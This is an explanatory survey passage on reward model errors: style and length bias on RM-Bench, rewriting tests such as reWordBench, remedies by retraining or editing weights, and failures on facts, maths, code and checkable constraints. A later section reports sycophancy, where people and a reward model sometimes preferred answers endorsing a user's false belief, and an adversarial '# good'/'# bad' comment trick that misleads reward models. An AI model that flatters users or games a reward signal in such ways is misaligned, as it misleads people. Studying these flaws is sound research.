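*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of style by varying the style of a right and a wrong response independently. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, so a reward model gains little by recognising a stronger model's writing. For chat questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own answers, and annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers and used known solutions or unit tests to find a right and a wrong one. In the safety items, the right response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and the wrong response does the opposite.

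GPT-4o's original responses are long and use Markdown, symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarised that version to make a brief one. With three versions of each response, every item has nine comparisons.

| | Wrong response: brief | Wrong response: detailed | Wrong response: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
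| Right response: brief | normal | hard | hard |
| Right response: detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Right response: detailed, with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Let $a_{s,t}$ be the pairwise accuracy when the right response has style $s$ and the wrong one has style $t$, numbering the styles from 1 (brief) to 3 (with Markdown). The three averages are

$$\text{easy} = \frac{a_{2,1}+a_{3,1}+a_{3,2}}{3}, \qquad \text{normal} = \frac{a_{1,1}+a_{2,2}+a_{3,3}}{3}, \qquad \text{hard} = \frac{a_{1,2}+a_{1,3}+a_{2,3}}{3}$$

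A rule that always picked the more elaborate response would score 100 percent on easy comparisons and 0 percent on hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three types. Every hard comparison has an easy counterpart with the two styles swapped, so easy accuracy minus hard accuracy gives the minimum share of comparisons whose ranking changes when the styles are swapped. For the Qwen3 model above, that minimum is 21.8 percent.

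The paper illustrates the problem using three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the right answer a score of 4.48. It gave 4.47 to a wrong answer that differed only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". With an extra clause at the end, the wrong answer scored 4.66, higher than the right answer.

### Scores on RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models and listed the twenty best, thirteen of which had a hard accuracy below 50 percent. The paper's summary gives 46.6 percent as the level that leading models reach, but that is the hard accuracy of one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall average. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had a higher hard accuracy, 56.1 percent.

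The table shows more recent figures. Skywork reported those for its V2 models, and Peng and colleagues list the rest.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 points |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% | 13.8 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 points |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 24.6 points |
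| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 points |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 38.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% | 44.4 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 46.8 points |

The top score may be inflated. Land and Bikel found that this model tends to agree with RM-Bench's wrong labels, some of which come from the versions of responses that were forced to be brief.

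WildReward-8B, which learned from users' follow-up messages, is nearly as accurate on hard comparisons as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but less accurate on easy ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain when an answer is long and wrong, which would teach the model not to rely on length. On the original RewardBench, WildReward-8B scores 86.0 percent, well below the other 8-billion-parameter models in the table.

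Part of the apparent progress since 2024 comes from differences in measurement. InternLM2-20B-Reward had a hard accuracy of 50.7 percent in the original paper, but Peng and colleagues list it at 62.8 percent. Other unchanged models also score around 10 points higher in later papers.

Model size also affects the results. From the 0.6-billion to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version, hard accuracy rises by 15.3 points and easy accuracy by only 1.6. This could happen even if both models reward length equally. Suppose both add 1.0 to the score of the more elaborate response. If the smaller model scores the content of the right answer 0.5 higher than that of the wrong one, and the larger model scores it 1.5 higher, only the smaller model gets the hard comparison wrong.

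Results by subject also suggest that reward models rely on style most when they can't judge the content. In chat, the brief right answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the detailed wrong ones average 406. The difference is much smaller in code, where the averages are 503 and 623. Yet Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on hard comparisons in code (30.7 percent) and mathematics (28.4 percent) than across all four subjects.

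High hard accuracy does not prove that a model ignores style, either. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model that Liu and colleagues used as an implicit reward model, had an accuracy of 57.5 percent on easy comparisons and 69.4 percent on hard ones. It seems to score plainer responses higher, which is also a bias, but one that raises hard accuracy.

Some reward models score correctness and verbosity separately, which should in principle keep length from affecting the correctness score. Liu and colleagues tested this with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong responses only on safety items. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily, so scoring verbosity separately did not help the model detect mistakes.

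### Comparing reward models' tastes with people's

Most labels in RM-Bench are based on facts, so a reward model gets no credit for sharing people's taste in style. When human choices are the standard, a reward model's preference for lists is an error only where people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people share such preferences by editing responses and asking people to judge the same pairs as the reward models.

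Each edit increased one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. These two rewrites formed a pair, so any traces of rewriting should affect both equally. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided the label. The researchers compared these labels with the choices of four scalar reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork's older collection of preference pairs.

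The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6 percent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than choosing at random. They preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time.

The reward models chose flattering responses slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 percent of pairs. Models and people can therefore choose flattery at similar rates overall and still disagree about many individual responses. General language models prompted as judges, included for comparison, preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

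Across the five features, the reward models conflicted with the majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. Part of this rate comes from how the researchers counted conflicts. Participants could declare a tie, and the formula treats any pair without a majority for the edited version as a preference for the plain one. It therefore counts an error when a reward model scores the edited version higher on a tied pair. Disagreement among the three participants also adds conflicts that no reward model could avoid.

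A reward model can prefer a feature more often than people do without making extra errors. If 60 percent of people prefer the longer response in every pair, a reward model matches the most choices by preferring it every time. Its preference rate is 40 points above people's, but no other ranking would be more accurate. There is stronger evidence of error when the model disagrees with the majority on particular pairs or prefers a feature that most people dislike. On the edited pairs, the features had a mean correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's.

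The edits also changed some of the content. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer about exercise mentions jogging, a daily duration and a stress hormone, which the shorter one does not. Someone may prefer it for that information. Vague versions likewise leave out facts, so preferring them is partly a failure to value content.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by using mathematics questions, because an answer can be shortened or padded without changing whether it is correct. The padded correct answers average 477 words. The paper proposes that reward models may take some account of length, as long as verbosity alone never makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one. For verified answers, this standard is fairer than requiring scores not to vary with length at all, which would ignore people's reasonable wish for an explanation.

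### Rewriting that should not change the ranking

Small changes in form can also alter rankings when neither response becomes more elaborate than the other. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote RewardBench items in 28 ways and checked whether reward models still preferred the right response. They tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all among the best on RewardBench.

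Some of the rewrites follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, including typos, paraphrases and errors from speech recognition. A third group is specific to the subject. For Python code, one rewrite shortens variable names and removes unnecessary spaces in both programs, which makes them harder to read but doesn't change what they do.

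The scalar reward model that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites. Accuracy dropped by similar amounts for scalar and generative reward models, and for small and large ones. It often fell below chance under the more adversarial rewrites. One of these adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the faulty one. Failing that test shows that a reward model can be misled, but is weak evidence about its errors on ordinary responses.

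In RewardBench's mathematics items, every right answer appears in a box made with the typesetting language LaTeX, and every wrong answer appears under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95 percent to as low as 73 percent, so the format must have determined the ranking of at least 22 percent of the pairs. If the format raised accuracy on the original items as much as it lowered it after the swap, accuracy without either cue would be around 84 percent. The original mathematics scores therefore partly measured whether a reward model recognised a format.

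The researchers also trained their own reward model and measured how much its accuracy dropped in each section of RewardBench. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 6.6 points in three sections and by 11.8 points in the safety section. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small sample, so some of the drop may come from changes in meaning.

### The cue in the training data

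Reward models' preference for long or formatted responses starts in the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites 2024 work by Singhal and colleagues, which found that the longer response was chosen in 56 to 63 percent of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on those datasets turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

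Formatting shows a similar imbalance. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork's older collection. When only one response in a pair used a list or similar structure, it was the chosen response 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies smaller cues as well as length, counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text symbols.

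Such cues can help predict which response people choose without being the reason they choose it. A writer who knows a subject may use more technical terms, and people may choose the answer for its accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that chosen responses in the training data tended to contain more jargon, but people favored jargon less when it was the only thing an edit had added. By contrast, people liked lists more in the edited pairs than the training labels suggested, perhaps because the list was the main difference they could see.

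The Bradley-Terry loss gives a reward model a reason to learn such a cue. Suppose people choose the longer response in 60 percent of pairs, whatever the content. Training then adds a bonus to the longer response of

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The bonus is small, but it determines which response ranks higher whenever the content scores differ by less than 0.41. A preference that holds in 60 percent of the labels is therefore applied to every close pair, which helps explain why reward models exaggerate imbalances in their data.

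Favoring longer responses can raise a reward model's accuracy. For example, a hypothetical model identifies the better response from its content in 40 percent of pairs but can't separate the two responses in the other 60 percent. If it guesses on those pairs, it gets half of them right, for an overall accuracy of 70 percent. If it picks the longer response instead, it gets 60 percent of them right, and its overall accuracy rises to 76 percent.

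| Test pairs | Guessing when unsure | Longer response when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pairs, 60% with the longer response chosen | 70% | 76% |
| Right response always longer | 70% | 100% |
| Both responses equally long (guessing in both cases) | 70% | 70% |
| Right response always shorter | 70% | 40% |

The last three rows resemble RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard averages. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's older collection, and it scored 87.6 percent on easy, 70.6 percent on normal and 42.4 percent on hard. A developer who tested such a model only on held-out pairs from the same collection would see the gain from length but not the loss, because the test pairs have the same imbalance as the training pairs.

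For human choices, that gain is partly genuine. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Li and colleagues of crowdsourced votes, which estimated that length was a dominant style factor in people's choices. A reward model that ignored length would therefore lose some accuracy on such votes, but it would stop making the errors that length causes on verified answers.

### Remedies that change the training

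One remedy is to add training pairs in which the rejected response has the style that the reward model favours. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward model further using the edited pairs, keeping the original preference labels.

After training against these features, the reward models disagreed with people 32.5 percent of the time on average, down from 39.4 percent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The reward models had not preferred lists or flattery more often than people did, so training against them reduced a preference that people shared. The average RewardBench score hardly changed, which shows that an overall benchmark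 can easily miss a new error of this kind.

Wu and colleagues used paraphrases instead. They trained on responses with human ratings and added a penalty when the reward model scored a response and its paraphrase differently. For a response $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the loss is

$$\left(r(x,y)-s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$, set to 10 in most of the experiments, controls how strongly the penalty counts. The table compares the result with ordinary training. "Rewritten" covers all the *reWordBench* changes that apply to a section.

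| RewardBench section | Ordinary training, original items | Ordinary training, rewritten items | Paraphrase penalty, original items | Paraphrase penalty, rewritten items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on rewritten items by 3.2 to 4.3 points in three sections, even though most of the rewrites were not paraphrases. It lowered accuracy on the original items by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On safety, accuracy fell on both versions, so the smaller gap between them isn't an improvement. Wu and colleagues think the cause may be the lack of explicit safety examples in the training data.

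A third approach keeps the training pairs but changes their weights. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model in the ordinary way, then sampled many slightly different versions of it. Giving a training pair more weight should improve accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons if the loss on that pair tends to rise and fall with the loss on those comparisons across the sampled versions. They estimated this relationship for every training pair, used it to set new weights, and retrained the model from scratch.

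The first of the two targets was worse results on easy comparisons and better results on hard ones, regardless of subject. The second had 15 parts, one for each combination of difficulty and subject, with safety split into requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
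| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| New weights, target by difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| New weights, target by difficulty and subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With the simpler target, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The reward model relied less on style, but it was no better at judging content when both responses had the same style. It also did much worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where it should prefer an answer to a refusal. The researchers traced most of this decline to a small class of training pairs, confirmed the cause by removing those pairs, and designed the second target in response. The second target reduced easy accuracy less, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

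Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from RM-Bench's own comparisons and labels, so the gains on that benchmark are not fully held-out results. They did not use RewardBench 2 to calculate the weights, and scores on it fell with both targets. However, weights calculated with Gemma 2 9B also reduced bias in other reward models, including the versions with 2 and 27 billion parameters and, to some extent, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

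### Remedies that edit a trained model

Retraining is expensive, so some researchers change only the weights, $w$, in the final linear layer of a finished scalar reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, look for a direction $C$ in which the model's internal representation of a response changes as a feature such as length changes. They then remove part of the weights along that direction:

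$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 changes nothing, while setting it to 1 stops movement along $C$ from affecting the score. The method uses the value that changes scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out training data within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, it uses only the responses and their scores, not people's preferences between responses, to select which features to correct.

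Across five reward models, correcting several features at once raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. These corrections did not depend on the benchmark's labels, unlike Wang and colleagues' weights. Two methods that gave the reward models more training reached only 56.8 and 54.5 percent.

The researchers also built a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which the person chose the shorter or less formatted response. The original reward models agreed with 20.3 to 50.7 percent of these votes, and average agreement rose from 32.8 to 50.8 percent after the edit. These figures make the reward models look worse than they are. If 60 percent of voters prefer the longer of two equally formatted responses, only the votes of the other 40 percent can enter the test, and a reward model that correctly predicts the majority disagrees with all of them. The gain shows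 that the edit reduces reliance on style, but not that the edited models predict a typical sample of votes better.

Wang and colleagues quote results for SteerRM, which also corrects a reward model without retraining it. On one Llama-based reward model, it raised accuracy by 10.3 points on hard comparisons, where style misleads, and lowered it by 5.5 points on easy ones, where style helps. Accuracy barely changed when styles matched. As with the new training weights, some of the errors moved from hard comparisons to easy ones.

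Removing length from the score can also conflict with what people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2025 work by Bu and colleagues on two older remedies. One balances the training data so that longer responses no longer win more often, and the other trains separate outputs for length and quality. Both weakened the link between length and score but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

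Better training pairs may avoid this trade-off. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is 28.0 points more accurate on hard comparisons than Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and 3.0 points more accurate on easy ones. The two were built from different language models, so the data may not account for the whole gain. Selecting 26 million pairs also took far more work than editing a finished model.

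## Errors over facts, reasoning and explicit instructions

Reward models make many mistakes even when length and formatting aren't misleading. Given two long mathematical solutions, most scalar reward models pick the correct one only about 70 percent of the time. When a prompt contains a precise instruction, the best of them fails on a third of the sets of four responses.

To isolate such mistakes, researchers can take a good response, change a fact, a reasoning step or a line of code, and check whether the score falls. Some of these planted errors are easy to detect, such as swapped roles in summaries, which OpenAI's reward model detected 97 percent of the time. Others barely affect the score. A wrong physics term in RM-Bench's answer about Schrödinger's cat lowered the score by 0.01 points. Results on planted errors may be too favourable, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models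 have more trouble with the errors language models make without being told to.

### False statements in long responses

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of a response and the position of an error affect how well reward models detect the error. Gemini 2.5 answered 100 prompts at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers inserted a false statement into one copy of each response and a similar but true statement at the same place in another copy. They also made pairs with harmful phrases and harmless counterparts.

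The number of insertions grew with length, from one at 1,000 tokens to eight at 8,000. If each insertion produced a separate pair, there would be 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) × 2 = 7,200 pairs, which matches the paper's total. Longer responses therefore probably still contain only one error, surrounded by more correct text.

The test compared one scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, with GPT-4o prompted as a judge. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than those at either end. Length affected the reward model much less, but the model was more accurate when the error was near the end.

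Huang and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to rely mainly on later text because the two sequences in a training pair start with the same prompt and differ only afterwards. Another possible cause is that many scalar reward models calculate the score from the network's representation of the last token, which may preserve recent text better than earlier text. The experiment doesn't test either explanation, and other reward models may behave differently.

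Training on longer responses does not seem to help scalar reward models. The researchers divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained separate models on each. The scalar models did about equally well on the long-form benchmark whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer text.

### Wrong steps in mathematical solutions

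The same benchmark includes 458 pairs of mathematical solutions averaging about 6,000 tokens each. In each pair, one solution has a correct result and the other has a wrong result, with naturally occurring errors. Sixteen scalar reward models scored between 65.3 and 78.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model included for comparison, scored 90.2 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar reward models cannot get much beyond 70 percent because they don't reason in writing.

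Other results from the paper cast doubt on that conclusion. The best scalar model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, matched GPT-4.1's 78.4 percent. Gemini's accuracy fell to 64.9 percent when it graded each solution separately instead of choosing between them. Part of that drop comes from ties, which counted as errors, but seeing both solutions may also help a judge find the step where they diverge. Scalar reward models can't make that comparison because they score each response alone.

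Model size made no visible difference on these pairs. Two of Malik and colleagues' reward models, built on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct, scored 72.9 and 72.3 percent.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole response, so researchers can test whether it finds the mistake. On a benchmark called ProcessBench, the model has to name the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. Its score combines the accuracy on faulty solutions, $a_f$, with the accuracy on correct ones, $a_c$:

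$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_c}{a_f + a_c}$$

A model that approved every solution would get an $F_1$ of 0, however many of the solutions were correct. A model that was right on 90 percent of the correct solutions but only 50 percent of the faulty ones would get 64.3.

Plain accuracy per step would hide such failures. Solutions in *PRMBench* (2025), another test of process reward models, average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so a model that approved every step would be right about 84 percent of the time. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 83,456 step labels for 6,216 problems. Its categories include circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and missing prerequisites.

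Labels for individual steps seem to be very important for finding the error in a solution. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a process reward model trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step annotations, had a very low $F_1$ on ProcessBench. The best overall result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale step-level supervision. Models trained on good labels can still miss errors. When Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues inserted false assumptions into solutions in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and another process reward model still gave many of the altered solutions high scores.

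One explanation is that these models' scores depend more on whether a solution is consistent with itself than on whether it answers the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the input and measured how much the scores changed. Removing the question changed them least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Removing the second half of the solution often changed them more than removing the first half.

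Removing the question from a process reward model's input also made little difference when it chose among solutions. A language model that solved 64.4 percent of problems in a single attempt reached 66.5 percent when the reward model chose the best of 16 attempts, and 66.1 percent when the reward model chose without the question.

This finding may be less troubling than it seems, because solutions usually repeat the important numbers from the question, so removing the question may take away little information. When Xu and colleagues instead replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, the scores changed much more. The reward model's scores therefore do depend on the question when the solution conflicts with it. Mistakes that contradict nothing in the question or the solution are more worrying, such as an unjustified assumption from which the later steps follow correctly.

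### Bugs in code

Small errors are easy to plant and verify in code. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) made single changes to correct Python programs, such as swapping a comparison or shifting a range by one, and kept the 7,358 versions that failed at least one test. On the held-out programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct correctly classified 62 percent of the buggy programs and 71 percent of the correct ones. If each program were paired with its buggy copy and ties earned half a point, pairwise accuracy would be 66.5 percent. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct is a small general coding model, not a reward model, so the result indicates how well a base model of that size can recognise such errors before any reward training.

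Some reward models favour code with natural errors over correct code. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examined 65 combinations of reward model and task. In six of them, incorrect responses outweighed correct ones among the top eighth of scores, and all six involved the same Python benchmark. The result depended on which language model had written the programs, and the study did not establish a cause.

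*CodeScaler* (2026) reports some patterns in the errors of its own code reward model. Programs that scored highest in their group but failed their tests were on average 28 percent longer than the top-scoring programs that passed, and they contained 37 percent more algorithmic keywords. Correct programs that scored lowest in their group tended to be short, and they used recursion more often. The reward model seems to give higher scores to programs with familiar signs of serious programming, even when those programs don't work.

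*Themis* (2026) found that, in every model family it tested, larger reward models were much better at judging functional correctness, which is whether a program does what the task requires. Apart from its own models, the most competitive were scalar models, which give a score without writing out a judgement, so a written judgement is not always necessary for spotting faulty code.

### Missing knowledge and missing evidence

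A scalar reward model scores a response in a single pass and cannot look anything up. It can detect a false date or an invented quotation only from what its base model learned and any facts it learned from the preference pairs. This may be why increasing the size of Skywork's Qwen3 models improved them much more on factuality than on mathematics.

A reward model that scores a response in a single reading also can't write out intermediate results. It does a fixed amount of computation on each token, while checking a proof or tracing a program can take many steps that depend on earlier ones. F/S-RM and o3-mini did better on JudgeBench when they reasoned more, which supports this explanation.

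Reward models may struggle to rank responses even when the prompt supplies the relevant documents, so missing facts may not be the whole problem. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested this with ContextualJudgeBench, which includes pairs where only one response sticks to the supplied documents. Before special training, the models scored only slightly above chance. Most were general language models that scored each response by the probability they assigned to its text, so the result is weaker evidence about purpose-built reward models.

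The researchers built legal training pairs in which the better response is faithful to the documents, or declines to answer when the documents are insufficient. Training on these and similar general pairs raised accuracy on their legal benchmark by up to 25.6 points. The benchmark has only 156 pairs, and a language model labelled both the training and test responses, so some of the gain may come from learning to match that model's labels. Training mainly on Australian criminal law also raised accuracy by 16.2 points on an outside test about American housing statutes, which suggests that the models learned something more general about using evidence.

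### Labels from annotators who did not check

A reward model can also miss errors because the people who labelled its training data missed them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write responses that were more or less assertive, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive responses. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factuality. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to reward unjustified confidence.

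In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's stated views. Given a correct answer and a well-written sycophantic one that endorsed a user's mistaken belief, both people and Anthropic's reward model sometimes preferred the sycophantic one.

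Song and colleagues searched the 8,433 HelpSteer2 responses with the highest helpfulness rating for ones that resembled a poorly rated response to a similar prompt. A language model checked 70 of these pairs and found that in 18, both responses had the same flaw despite their opposite ratings. It found only four such cases among 70 random pairs. The flaws included invented citations, wrong calendar dates and ignored formatting instructions. The researchers suggest that raters favour fluent, well-formatted falsehoods, but they did not ask the raters why they gave high marks.

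The closest recent result on sycophancy is the flattery test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which reward models chose flattering responses slightly less often than people did. This test neither confirms nor refutes the 2023 result, because praising a user is different from endorsing a false belief.

Skywork's labelling experiment is the best evidence that checking helps, because labels improved the reward model far more when annotators had search engines and other tools. The reward model had no access to those tools, so the benefit must have come through the labels.

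### Constraints that a program can check

If a user asks for an answer without the letter u, one line of code can check the answer by searching it for a u. The same check works for a poem or a tax guide.

A reward model can check for the letter u only much less directly. It receives text as tokens, often whole words, each represented by a list of numbers rather than a series of letters. To find a u, it must have learned how each token is spelled, and any violation it detects must then affect the final score. If a model judged each word correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 200 words of a response right in only 13 percent of cases.

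Ordinary training does little to teach a reward model to check for forbidden letters, because few preference pairs depend on spelling and annotators can miss such letters too. The constraint may also conflict with qualities people usually reward. An answer that avoids the letter u will often sound less natural than one that uses it once, and a reward model that has mostly learned to reward fluency may score the second answer higher.

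A reward model can miscount even when it writes out its reasoning. In an example from Liu and Wang, a user asks for college recommendations that use the letter p at least 15 times. One response has 16 p's and the other has 13. Rubric-ARM, a generative reward model that compares responses using written criteria, ranked the response with 13 higher in both presentation orders and all three repeats, although its output included the correct rule. Its explanation in one order was that only this response had enough p's, and in the other order that neither did but this one came closer.

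Many constraints can't be checked by counting. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) has 842 instructions with a wider range of constraints, including some that span several turns of a conversation. For each instruction, a judge ranks responses from a single language model by how well they comply. People's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.755 with the reference ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.609 for Gemini-3-Pro prompted as a judge. A program could not settle all the cases where people disagreed with the reference.

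### Reward models that run their own checks

Liu and Wang built a generative reward model, ReVeR, that can write and run short Python programs. One 4-billion-parameter model reads only the user's request and turns it into hard rules, which a response must satisfy, and principles, which a response can satisfy to varying degrees. A second model judges each response separately. It can run a program to check a word limit or a forbidden letter, and uses ordinary reasoning for criteria such as relevance.

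Each hard rule scores 0 or 1, and each principle scores between 0 and 100. If $h_i$ are the scores for the hard rules and $q_j$ those for the $m$ principles, the total is

$$S = \sum_i h_i + \frac{1}{101\,m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j$$

The second term is always below 1, so satisfying one more hard rule outweighs any advantage on the principles. In the college example, ReVeR's program counted the letters correctly, and the two responses scored 3.10 and 2.00. The first response therefore satisfied three hard rules and the second only two. The first averaged about 10 out of 100 on the principles, probably because it recommended no college.

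The table shows results on three of the paper's benchmarks. Random guessing would score 25 percent in the first two columns and 50 percent in the third.

| Model | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | RewardBench 2, focus | JudgeBench, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeR's base model, untrained, with the same tools | 27.7% | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| ReVeR, trained on a larger model's judgements | 51.5% | 75.3% | 59.3% |
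| ReVeR, after further reinforcement learning | 55.0% | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| The same, averaging five judgements | 59.4% | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B, no tools | 41.9% | 89.4% | 60.9% |

ReVeR scores 55.0 percent on precise instructions, 13.1 points above Rubric-ARM, the best other model in the comparison. On focus, where counting doesn't help, it trails by 19.8 points. One would expect this pattern if the programs were useful.

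The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the tools. The untrained base model had the same tools and scored barely above chance, so access alone achieved little. ReVeR's training data also included prompts with constraints similar to those in the test. The main results do not include a version with the same training but no Python interpreter, which would separate the two effects.

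The comparison also leaves out the strongest scalar reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 50.0 percent on the same domain without tools, and with 160 prompts, its difference from ReVeR could be due to chance. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 66.3 percent, but that figure is uncertain because the model agreed with suspect labels.

Better instructions to a judge can also produce large gains without tools. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 labelled examples from each domain to write reusable guidance on comparing responses. With this guidance, the general language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 45.0 to 76.1 percent on precise instructions and from 69.1 to 84.4 percent on factuality. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained about 12 or 13 points on each.

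Those figures are not comparable with ReVeR's. Writing the guidance used 100 of the 160 precise-instruction prompts, leaving only 60 for the test. The guidance may also partly describe how this benchmark assigns its labels. The results do show that a judge able to check constraints can still fail on them because it gives them the wrong priority.

Higher accuracy can also hide a reduced focus on explicit requirements. Reinforcement learning improved ReVeR's accuracy on precise instructions by 3.5 points, but on a separate set of instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules among its criteria fell from 66.1 to 52.5 percent. Some of the dropped criteria were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and more of the new ones were general qualities, such as accuracy. Training had rewarded criteria for distinguishing between two given responses, which a requirement met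 by both cannot do.

### Error types compared

The table lists the error types that have a usable measurement. The rates for off-topic answers, false facts and broken instructions are for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and those for code and elaborate wrong answers are for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The other rates cover several models. The rate expected by chance differs between sets of four responses and pairs, so the rates do not strictly rank the error types by difficulty.

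| Error | Error rate (chance) | Test | Larger model | Different training data | Tools or written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring an off-topic answer | 1.6% (75%) | RewardBench 2, focus | Little room to improve | Helps | No benefit shown |
| Missing false facts | 15.4% (75%) | RewardBench 2, factuality | Helps: accuracy rises from 58.2% to 79.8% between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters | Helps, though training and test labels may share biases | Search untested in the reward model; it helps annotators |
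| Missing claims that supplied documents don't support | Slightly below 50% (50%) | ContextualJudgeBench | Unclear | Helps: up to 25.6 points on a legal test | Untested |
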